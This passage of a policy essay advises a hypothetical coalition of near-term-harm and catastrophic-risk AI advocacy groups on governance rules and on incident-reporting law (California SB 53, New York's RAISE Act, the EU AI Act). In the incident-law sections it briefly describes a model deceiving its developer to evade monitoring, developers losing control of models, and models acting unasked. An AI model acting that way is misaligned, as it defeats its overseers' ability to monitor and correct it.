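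Most advice on setting a coalition's rules comes from organisers. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 political science articles from 1985 to 2023, but concentrated on why groups form or join coalitions rather than how they should run them. In *Social movement coalitions* (2017), Van Dyke and Amos concluded that researchers still needed to study how a coalition's structure affects how long it lasts.

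*Blueprint for a Multiracial, Cross-Class Climate Movement* (Smithson-Stanley and Zhou, 2025) is the most detailed practical guide, drawing on five American climate campaigns and dozens of interviews. Dwidar gives similar advice in Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences*. But the article quotes Smithson-Stanley, who also co-wrote *Designing Resilient Coalitions* (with Zack and colleagues), the research synthesis behind much of the climate guide. The agreement between the two guides is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

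### Scope and form

A coalition can cover one bill, one subject or a whole programme. The narrower the scope, the more disagreements members can leave outside it. New York's climate coalition, NY Renews, defined itself as an alliance for state laws on fair climate policy, and an organiser told Smithson-Stanley and Zhou that this definition helped members judge requests to take on something new. Even so, when the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in climate and jobs, appeared in 2018, members argued over how much of it to adopt, and several groups left.

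Members should also write down what they will not accept. Before drafting a 2018 ballot measure, a coalition in Washington state ruled out cap-and-trade, a market in permits to pollute. One of its leaders recalled that once the essentials were fixed, members could negotiate everything else.

Outside events can still bring an excluded issue back. Van Dyke and Amos describe Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion but had worked with the National Organization for Women against domestic violence. As abortion became central to American feminism after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, the group had increasing trouble finding partners. The two AI camps could leave a ban on superintelligence out of their agreement, but that would work only until one camp's supporters started treating the ban as a test of loyalty.

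The form of an alliance depends partly on how long partners want it to last. In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied successful and failed attempts to build "event coalitions", alliances around a single protest, in Seattle in 1999. Common interests were necessary but not sufficient. Partners also had to expect some benefit from pooling resources and make believable promises to deliver those resources and settle disputes.

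Alliances that last longer need more common ground. Van Dyke and Amos found that groups with quite different ideologies can manage a loose, temporary alliance but need a closer fit if they meet often and plan together.

According to Van Dyke and Amos, Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) found that American abortion-rights groups joined forces in response to threats, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, and to opportunities, such as states loosening their laws. Supporters give more money at such times, so groups compete less for it. A permanent coalition also has to survive quieter years, when its office may compete with its own members for donors. A labour and environmental network in Wisconsin lasted ten years, then collapsed partly because unions provided less staff and other support.

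Many coalitions avoid this problem by having no office. SMACNA, an American contractors' trade association, writes in *About Coalition Lobbying* that most lobbying coalitions are informal and have no dedicated staff or budget. Dwidar tracked about 1,700 social justice coalitions and classed roughly 45% as informal. These tended to be less successful than coalitions with lasting rules on membership, leadership and decisions. Money could explain some of this difference, since a rich coalition can afford both better lobbyists and a permanent structure.

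Members will not contribute equally, whatever form the alliance takes. The political scientist Kevin Hula distinguished a coalition's leaders from "specialists", who help with particular tasks, and "tag alongs", who may do little more than lend their names. Leaders were a minority in the typical health coalition that Heaney and Leifeld studied, but 8 of the 12 members were leaders in one that included large business associations.

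A sensible response is to have two kinds of membership. Groups that commit staff get a vote, and groups that only want to endorse the bill go on a public list. Leslie Cagan, a veteran organiser in NY Renews, recommended something similar based on experience, but nobody seems to have compared coalitions with and without the public list.

### Who decides when the camps are unequal

Suppose eight groups focused on near-term harms and four focused on catastrophic risk form a coalition to pass an AI incident-reporting law. Each group has committed staff to the coalition, so each gets a vote.

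Dwidar and the climate guide both advise that having a clear rule and using it consistently matters more than which rule it is. That seems too relaxed for a coalition of two unequal camps. With twelve members, a simple majority is seven votes and two-thirds is eight, so the eight near-term harm groups could decide everything by themselves under either rule. The other four would be publicly listed as members but could only advise.

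Unanimity prevents this, but it lets any one of the twelve stop a decision. NY Renews used "consensus minus one", which meant that at least two members had to object to block a decision. At times the coalition also let a single environmental justice group pause a decision, to protect groups that larger organisations had often overruled. The Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition aimed for consensus on its steering committee and allowed a two-thirds vote when that failed.

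The twelve organisations could instead require separate majorities, meaning five of the eight near-term harm groups and three of the four catastrophic risk groups, so that neither camp could outvote the other. But two catastrophic risk groups could then block something the other ten organisations wanted, while it would take four near-term harm groups to do the same. Some of the near-term harm groups would probably call this unfair, with reason.

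A less rigid option is to require nine votes of twelve. The eight near-term harm groups would then need at least one vote from the other camp, though one friendly group would be enough. This protection also weakens as the coalition grows. If four more near-term harm groups joined, the three-quarters threshold would rise to twelve votes, and that camp could again meet it alone. With separate majorities, neither camp could outvote the other by recruiting allies.

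Separate majorities require each member to vote as part of one camp, which is awkward for an organisation such as the Future of Life Institute that now campaigns on both kinds of harm. Members should choose a camp when they join and should need the other members' consent to switch.

Routine decisions, such as when to hold a press conference, don't need such a heavy procedure. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a review of research for a criminal justice funder, describes an "opt-in" model in which a central body sets the strategy without seeking full consensus on every decision. The twelve could leave routine work to a small committee with members from both camps and keep separate majorities for the text of the bill, public endorsements and new members.

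### Speaking, acting alone and sharing money

A coalition can appoint one spokesperson, have one from each camp, or let members speak only for themselves. A single spokesperson is easier for reporters and legislators to follow, but it is hard to find someone all twelve organisations would trust to answer a question about human extinction. Groups fighting the Line 3 oil pipeline in Minnesota required explicit approval from every organisation named in a joint message, a rule that is safe but slow.

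Coalition members could also divide the subjects they speak on. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of labour and community groups whose alliance lasted partly because the community groups let the unions represent workers. In the AI coalition, a labour group could answer questions about workplace injuries, and a catastrophic risk group could answer questions about models that evade their controls. If someone asks how likely a catastrophe is, either group can reply that members disagree but that the bill is useful anyway.

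Members also need to know what they may say in their own names. The strictest rule, recommended by a set of protest guidelines called the St. Paul Principles, is to keep all criticism of partners private. That rule would suit an AI coalition badly, because a near-term harm group that stopped criticising talk of extinction might lose members who joined because of that criticism. But complete freedom is also risky. The Laborers' union left the BlueGreen Alliance over positions that other members had taken on the Keystone XL pipeline.

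The twelve could allow any public disagreement except an attack on the agreed text, and ask for a day's notice of anything likely to embarrass a partner. Similarly, when a subcommittee of the Illinois coalition decided against a press statement, a member that felt strongly could issue one in its own name. This let members criticise state officials without damaging the coalition's relations with them.

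The coalition also needs a rule for private meetings with AI companies. *The Logic of Brokerage*, by Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, argues that an interest group that keeps in touch with its opponents can gain lasting advantages as an insider but risks its reputation and its members' loyalty. A ban on these meetings would deprive the coalition of useful information, and some catastrophic risk groups would ignore it. The coalition could more easily enforce a duty to tell the other groups about any offer that concerns the shared bill.

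Almost all the evidence on money comes from organisers, who agree that it affects decisions whatever the voting rules are. In Washington state, oil companies and their allies spent more than $30 million against the 2018 measure. Two of the coalition's leaders recalled that its own campaign then shifted from local organising to the advertising that its wealthier members preferred. NY Renews raised money from foundations and distributed it to members, giving more to smaller groups. The AI coalition could at least share its budget with members and state that paying more does not earn extra votes.

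Credit is easier to share, but members should still decide early who testifies first, whose logo appears where, and whether a group may claim credit for passing the law when talking to its donors.

### A late amendment, rule by rule

The bill is a few votes short on the last day of the session. At noon the sponsor offers to drop the bill's worker protections in return for yes votes from several undecided legislators. Those protections require employers to report injuries that AI systems cause to staff and forbid them to punish staff who speak up. The sponsor wants an answer by six.

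The four catastrophic risk groups would accept the amended bill because it keeps the duties on AI developers. So would three of the near-term harm groups, which work mainly on children and privacy. The other five would refuse because they joined largely for the worker protections. By the break-even calculation used earlier, a group that thinks the amended bill is worth a fifth of the original should accept it only if the amendment makes the bill at least five times as likely to pass.

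The table compares this offer with a second one, in which the sponsor would drop the duty to report near misses. All eight near-term harm groups would accept the second offer, but all four catastrophic risk groups would reject it.

| Rule | Fewest members who can block | Drop worker protections (7 accept, 5 refuse) | Drop near-miss reports (8 accept, 4 refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (7 of 12) | 6 | Accepted | Accepted |
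| Two-thirds (8 of 12) | 5 | Refused | Accepted |
| Three-quarters (9 of 12) | 4 | Refused | Refused |
| Consensus minus one (11 of 12) | 2 | Refused | Refused |
| Unanimity | 1 | Refused | Refused |
| Separate majorities (5 of 8 and 3 of 4) | 2 of the four, or 4 of the eight | Refused | Refused |

Under a simple majority rule, most of the larger camp can lose the clause they joined for, even though the rule seems to favor them. In a coalition of twelve split eight to four, the four vote together and need only three allies from the larger camp to pass an offer that drops the clause the other five want. Under a two-thirds rule, the same offer falls one vote short, so its sponsor will press whichever of the five seems most likely to give in.

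The sponsor can still make the change if the coalition refuses the offer. The coalition would then have to decide whether to oppose the amended bill, but only five members want to, which is too few under any of these rules. The coalition can therefore neither accept the change nor oppose it, and if it stays silent, the sponsor may keep listing all twelve members as supporters.

The coalition therefore needs a default as well as a voting rule. Each camp could list in advance the clauses it considers essential, and the coalition's endorsement would lapse if the legislature removed one without the coalition's approval. Members could then support or oppose the bill in their own names. But a shrewd sponsor would see that the four would probably still support the bill, and would drop the worker protections with little fear.

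A stronger promise would forbid members to endorse the bill if any listed clause were removed. In Washington, the coalition's early members promised one another that they would not abandon the coalition for side deals with opponents. A promise like that would make the five much safer, but it might require the four to withhold support from a law they think could help prevent a catastrophe. A group that expects disaster within a few years would be strongly tempted to break its word, and its partners should consider that before relying on the promise.

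A coalition's directors also can't always meet before a negotiating deadline. NY Renews prepared a "red lines" document for its negotiators in 2019. The Illinois coalition relied on two negotiators at the state capitol whom members had come to trust over years of discussion. Both states passed major climate laws, though giving negotiators a good mandate was at most one of the reasons.

Some research supports the case for written limits. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* models lobbyists as balancing their members' wishes against the need to please legislators and the resources that allies would bring. Interviews about six issues in Congress between 1999 and 2002 suggested that a group's members had only limited power to constrain its lobbyists. A negotiator who needs the sponsor's goodwill next year has a reason to accept this year's offer.

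The twelve could send one negotiator from each camp and let them jointly accept any change outside the two lists. A change to a listed clause would go to an emergency vote with separate majorities, and a member who didn't answer by the deadline would count as refusing.

### Leaving, expelling and stopping

Members should be free to leave, because an organisation that stays against its will can do more damage inside the coalition than outside it. They could still promise to give a week's notice and to keep the coalition's negotiating positions confidential after they leave.

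Expelling members is harder, but a coalition may need to do it. In 2019 some solar and wind companies in the Illinois coalition launched their own bill, which kept the support for renewable energy but left out everything else the coalition wanted. The steering committee asked the industry representatives involved to leave, and they formed a rival coalition. The broader law still passed two years later, despite the loss of these powerful members.

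If a coalition sets a date to review whether it should continue, members can end it then without anyone having to resign. ORS Impact's review recommends regular checks on what is working, but the twelve could go further and let the coalition end after each legislative session unless both camps vote to renew it. Washington's alliance continued after its 2018 defeat, but several of the leaders who had held it together left their organisations, the remaining members divided over a new cap-and-trade bill, and the alliance dissolved in 2022. An earlier vote on whether to continue might not have saved it, but it would have made the new leaders say what they still wanted from one another.

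### Early signs of failure

Organisers and case studies describe several warning signs, though nobody has tested how well they predict a break-up. One is partners learning about each other's actions from the press. Van Dyke and Amos describe a 1960s alliance between activists in Northern Ireland and supporters in the United States. The Americans sometimes found out about protests from newspapers, and poor communication contributed to the alliance's collapse. If a member of the AI coalition learns of a partner's deal from the press, the committee should ask that partner to tell everyone, that day, what it offered and to whom. A partner that broke the rules should lose its place in the negotiations.

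One camp may also end up writing every draft, even for an innocent reason such as having the only lawyers. The other camp will then gradually stop feeling that the bill is its own. The committee can give that camp the next draft and use shared money to hire a lawyer of its choosing. Inviting comments on a finished text is a poor substitute, and community groups in several of the climate campaigns complained of being consulted this way.

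A director who stops attending and sends junior staff may not be a sign of trouble, since many members of any coalition do little work, but it is more worrying if the group used to lead. Decisions slow down because the junior person has to ask permission, and under the twelve-member rules a group's absence counts as a refusal. Someone the director trusts should ask them whether the coalition is still worth the time. If it isn't, the group can give up its vote and remain a public supporter.

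An article calling extinction risk a distraction is normal in this coalition, but one accusing a partner of selling out the shared bill is a sign of trouble. Under the Illinois coalition's principles, an aggrieved person was to approach the other directly before anyone else got involved. Serious complaints went to a committee, and the accused had to explain themselves to the members, who could expel them. The AI coalition would need people from both camps on a similar committee.

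### Lobbying in parallel

The twelve organisations could avoid most of these rules by not forming a coalition. Each would then lobby for incident reporting in its own way, with no obligations to the others.

The unsuccessful campaign against the Line 3 pipeline brought together tribes, environmental groups and landowners. It never had a central body that could approve or forbid anyone's plans, although up to forty organisations agreed on temporary rules for large events. This loose structure had legal advantages, since groups suing to stop the pipeline had to keep their distance from people physically blocking it. But when some protesters occupied private land, some landowners who had been helping to pay for the lawsuits stopped giving.

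Parallel lobbying suits the two AI camps. A catastrophic risk group can keep its Republican contacts without answering for its partners' views on discrimination. A near-term harm group doesn't have to explain the other camp's donors to its own members. Legislators may also learn more from two groups that studied the bill separately than from a joint letter whose signatories have agreed to keep their doubts private.

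But it gives very little protection against the late amendment. The sponsor would ask the four catastrophic risk groups to accept the amendment, they would agree, and the worker protections would be gone without anyone breaking a promise. Dwidar also found that groups acting alone tended to do worse than coalitions with lasting rules, though again it is unclear how much of the difference was due to money.

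The groups could lobby separately but agree to show one another their public statements a day early and pass on any offer that affected the bill. The five that wanted worker protections would then hear about the sponsor's proposal at noon, with six hours left to fight it.

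## Choosing AI measures that both camps can support

Laws much like the one the twelve imaginary organisations wanted already exist. California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois a year later. The European Union also has rules for general-purpose models. The two camps would therefore spend much of their time deciding which existing clauses to defend or widen, and which of their favourite measures to leave out.

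### What the laws require in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the model for the other two state laws. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 basic computer operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model. Such companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. Only these larger companies face the law's civil fines.

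New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and adopted California's main definitions almost word for word.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
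|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the main duties | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Over 10^25, or chosen by the European Commission for other reasons |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Harm definition | "Catastrophic risk": over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | "Serious incident": includes one death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
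| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

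Illinois uses the same basic design but adds yearly independent audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026).

Congress could still override all three state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Justice Department also has a task force that targets California's AI laws, among others, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). But Moses still listed SB 53 as current law on 17 November, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden any of the three.

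### Measures with something for both camps

Incident reporting gives catastrophic risk groups a chance to learn about a dangerous model before it causes greater harm. It also gives near-term harm groups somewhere to send complaints, since California's SB 53 lets members of the public file reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so everyone else gets only an anonymised yearly summary, the first due in January 2027. Near-term harm groups therefore give up the chance to see which company hurt whom, while catastrophic risk groups give up very little as long as the definition of an incident reflects their concerns.

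Protecting whistleblowers is probably the easiest joint demand, because employees may know about either kind of harm long before outsiders do. Under SB 53, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting a danger contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of every danger. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause.

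The two camps could ask for whistleblower protection for everyone who works on a model, including contractors who label data or moderate content. They could also ask that it cover reports of discrimination and harm to children. Neither camp would lose anything it wants, though companies would face possible reports from more people.

Published safety plans benefit the two camps less equally. A large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects its models from theft, and it must then follow its plan. Catastrophic risk groups get promises that the attorney general can enforce. Near-term harm groups get little because the law focuses on catastrophic risk, as the title of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) indicates. Their support may also help companies look responsible when they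 keep promises they wrote themselves.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries will become a formality if companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. A coalition could ask for plans that also cover discrimination and risks to minors, which would make the plans longer but give the second camp a promise to enforce.

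Somebody also has to check whether companies keep these promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to do this and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. Illinois became the first state to require audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

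The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, shows how an audit clause can work. A large developer would have to give an outside verifier the unredacted versions of its public documents. The verifier would check whether the company had followed its plan, whether its redactions were proper, and whether its public statements matched the evidence. The company couldn't make payment depend on the result, and the verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work.

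Near-term harm groups have years of experience with auditing, so they could help write these rules. But an auditor who only compares a company with its own plan will not look for discrimination if the plan doesn't mention it, so these groups should probably bargain over what the plan covers before bargaining over who audits it. California has passed laws on voluntary audits and on registering auditors. In September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily.

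Liability would let people who were harmed sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying might make companies more careful. This suits near-term harm groups very well. It helps catastrophic risk groups less, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. Some of these groups would therefore also want compulsory insurance or safety rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions before it passed. The RAISE Act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue under it.

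Legislators might also require audits in exchange for protecting audited companies from lawsuits. A catastrophic risk group could accept that trade, but a group representing injured people could not. Under California's milder, voluntary scheme, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle whether the company is liable. Existing law still applies in both states. A revised EU directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

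Rules for chatbots used by minors have a clearer public appeal. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user, to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is AI and take steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York also has chatbot rules.

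Catastrophic risk groups gain little directly from such rules and give up some lobbying time, but they would gain working relationships with parents' groups and conservative family organisations, and a precedent for regulating how a model behaves. California's duties towards "known" minors also do not require every adult to prove their age, which is the point on which child-safety and civil liberties groups disagree.

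### Measures that divide them

Licensing would require companies to get government permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. Catastrophic risk groups would get a chance to stop a dangerous system before it exists. For groups focused on near-term harms, licensing could give a few licensed companies more power and add no protection from the smaller systems that landlords and employers use.

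The RAISE Act contains a much weaker form of this idea. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the regulator doesn't decide whether the model is safe. Both camps could support this kind of registration while disagreeing about whether it should ever become a licence.

A joint campaign should still leave out a halt to superintelligence, because it is hard to narrow that proposal enough for sceptics to accept it. Some near-term harm groups may like slowing the companies down, but others will fear that such a bill makes the industry's marketing more believable.

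Limits on open-weight models divide people who fear misuse from people who fear corporate power. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing weights. The EU exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those it considers to pose systemic risk. The camps might agree on testing before release, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They would still have to agree on what happens after a bad result.

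Data centre moratoria appeal both to residents who want relief from noise and rising electricity bills and to some people worried about catastrophe, who want to slow the growth of computing power. Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025. But companies can build in another state or country, and construction unions would lose work they are counting on, as they did with Keystone XL. It is also hard to amend a moratorium on particular sites to compensate those unions. An alliance that includes construction unions should probably take no joint position on moratoria and let its members decide their own.

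Security agencies know things about weapons that a university auditor shouldn't have access to, so having them run the tests could give catastrophic risk groups better tests for dangerous abilities. But near-term harm groups that work on surveillance or policing might be asked to give more influence to agencies they are suing, and the results could stay secret. Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy run tests before release. A civilian office could instead run them, borrow experts for questions about weapons, and publish what it safely can.

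The laws that have passed do not fully cover government use of AI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Near-term harm groups worried about military or immigration uses of AI should read those two clauses before endorsing a similar bill elsewhere.

| Measure | Near-term harm groups | Catastrophic risk groups | Where it is law | Joint demand? |
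|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gain a place for complaints, accept secret reports | Gain early warnings, accept more reports to sort | California; New York and Illinois from 2027; EU | Yes, with a wider definition |
| Whistleblower protection | Gain evidence of hidden harm | Gain evidence of hidden danger | California, for some employees | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Gain little unless plans cover present harms | Gain enforceable promises | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes, if plans cover both |
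| Independent audits | Gain a role for their expertise | Gain a check on companies' promises | Illinois from 2028 | Yes |
| Liability | Gain compensation | Gain some deterrence, may lose industry support | General injury law; EU product rules | Yes, but hard to pass |
| Chatbot rules for minors | Gain direct protection | Gain new partners, give up lobbying time | California, New York | Yes, without universal age checks |
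| Licensing | Risk entrenching large companies | Gain a veto before harm | Not in these laws | No, though registration may work |
| Halt to superintelligence | Spend influence on a danger many doubt | Gain what some want most | Not in these laws | No |
| Open-weight limits | Risk greater dependence on large companies | Gain protection against misuse | Not in these laws | No |
| Data centre moratoria | Gain local relief, lose construction unions | Gain a possible slowdown | Some local governments | No |
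| Tests by security agencies | Risk secrecy and more surveillance | Gain expertise on weapons | Not in these laws | Only under civilian control |

These are judgements about typical organisations, and the last column would change with the partners. An alliance of parents' groups and catastrophic risk groups, for example, might agree on licensing but could break up over age checks.

### Rewriting the incident clause

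SB 53's incident rule covers four types of incident, and only one has a threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, though people often describe the whole rule that way. Two others require a single death or bodily injury, caused either by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or by the developer losing control of the model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

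The rule still misses most of the harm that near-term harm groups work on. If a chatbot working as its developer intended encouraged a teenager to kill himself, it wouldn't be clear that anyone had lost control of it. If 60 teenagers died this way after separate conversations, the deaths still wouldn't come from "a single incident". A system that wrongly rejected thousands of tenants wouldn't cause injury or property damage as the law uses those terms.

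Catastrophic risk groups also lost something when New York amended its RAISE Act. The original definition of a safety incident included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives examples, such as a model acting in ways no user had asked for. The amendment removed this definition, so a model's failed attempt at something dangerous may now go unreported unless the model also deceives its developer.

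A new clause could therefore offer something to each camp:

> A frontier developer must report to the state, within 15 days, any critical safety incident, any event that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of one, and any death to which one of its general-purpose models materially contributed. It must also report any pattern of 20 or more similar events in twelve months in which one of its general-purpose models materially contributed to a serious injury, or to an unlawful refusal of housing, work, credit, health care or public benefits. It must report the pattern within 30 days of the twentieth event. The state may also identify a pattern from complaints by the public, and must publish the number and kinds of patterns each year.

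Part (a) brings back near misses. Part (b) drops the requirement that somebody lost control, and part (c) counts together harms that look like isolated mistakes to the people who suffer them. For example, a rejected tenant can't tell whether the same system has rejected others for the same bad reason. The phrase "materially contributed" is already in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. With it, a company doesn't have to report every sad event involving someone who once used its chatbot. The number 20 is a compromise, so the state should be able to change it.

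The clause would add duties only for firms that SB 53 already covers. Those are the developers of the largest general-purpose models, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Extending part (c) to landlords, employers and lenders who use AI would protect many more people, but it could cover thousands more businesses.

There is no public count yet of reports under SB 53, so an estimate has to use invented numbers. Suppose the law covers six developers and currently produces five reports a year. Each developer also has two near misses and learns of 100 credible cases of harm, including ten deaths. Of the other 90 cases, 60 fall into three patterns of 20 and the rest don't form a pattern. If a report takes ten hours to review and an official works 1,800 hours a year, the workload looks like this:

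| Version | Firms covered | Reports a year | Officials needed to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it is | 6 | 5 | Almost none |
| The new clause | 6 | 95 | About half of one |
| Every harm reported separately | 6 | 617 | About three and a half |
| The new clause, plus one pattern report each from 1,000 businesses using AI | 1,006 | 1,095 | About six |

Counting patterns rather than individual cases makes the biggest difference among the six developers. It also partly addresses the catastrophic risk groups' fear that reports about screening software will bury a report about a model that escaped its controls. The state could reduce that danger further by sending pattern reports to its civil rights or consumer agency and keeping near-miss reports with the emergency office.

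Votes are harder to estimate. SB 53 passed the California Senate by 29 to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A bill normally needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, so SB 53 could have lost eight senators but only four Assembly members. If six Assembly members withdrew their support over the new clause, its supporters would need two more votes from the 28 members who hadn't voted either way.

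The partners could try to identify those members. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* records that the Service Employees International Union supported SB 53, and a clause about injuries and unlawful refusals of work would give the union more reason to call undecided legislators. A stricter bill also need not lose votes, judging by Illinois, where the House passed the audit requirement unanimously (Varona 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). But discrimination is a more partisan issue than audits, and part (c) would probably lose more votes in a Republican legislature than part (b). The governor can also veto a bill that passes comfortably, as Newsom did with a stricter predecessor of SB 53 in 2024.

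The near-term harm group has to decide whether this is enough. It would learn about deaths and patterns involving the largest developers' models, but not about a tenant-screening program that uses none of them. A catastrophic risk group would regain near-miss reporting, so it should be willing to call part (c) essential and refuse to endorse a bill without it. If it isn't willing, the near-term harm group will know before the last day of the session that its partner may give up part (c).

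### When the threshold gets old

All of these duties depend on which models the law covers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed that these models needed much more computing power.

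The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to a clarification by the company noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count later training, so a model below 10^26 on Anthropic's count seems to be below the legal threshold as well.

SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish catastrophic risk assessments for such a model, although it may do so anyway. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the law only encourages the company to report it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

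Anthropic is probably still covered by SB 53. Kaplan's statement concerns "most" models, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the company's largest, Fable and Mythos, are above the threshold. A company needs only one such model to count as a frontier developer. Whistleblower protection then extends to dangers from all the company's general-purpose models, because that part of the law uses a wider definition. For this reason, the protection has held up better over time than the reporting rules.

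The $500 million revenue test doesn't fill the gap. It only identifies the larger companies among those that have already crossed 10^26, so a rich company with no model above that line would have no duties under SB 53. New York's original act had a test that might have helped. It covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such test.

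The EU is in a better position. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate models below it based on their abilities, number of users and other criteria. The Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation.

Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily confirm that, since companies usually keep these figures secret.

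A lower threshold will also become outdated. Suppose developers find ways each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. A model that took 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. It would fall below the new threshold in slightly more than two years. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, that would happen in about 15 months.

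The partners could instead make a company's duties cover all its general-purpose AI once one of its models is above the threshold, as the new incident clause does. This rule is easy to apply, and it would have covered Anthropic's smaller models in 2026 if Fable or Mythos is above the threshold. It would fail if a company stopped training models that large, so the law would also need a way to add companies based on what their models can do or how much they spend on AI research.

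Tests of ability are closer to what both camps care about, but a developer can't know the results before training begins. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. It can help forecast a model's strength, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. Computing power is easier to forecast, though outsiders can't see it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

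California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can change the number. New York's regulator will make its first recommendations a year after California's.

People who accepted the threshold in SB 53 as a compromise now have to decide whether to reopen it, as do those who accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research. Catastrophic risk groups have the most obvious reason to ask for a lower threshold. But a new bill would also let opponents reopen the fines, the secrecy rules and everything else in SB 53, and near-term harm groups could reasonably ask for the wider incident clause in return for their help.

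## What joint campaigns on AI law have achieved, 2023 to 2026

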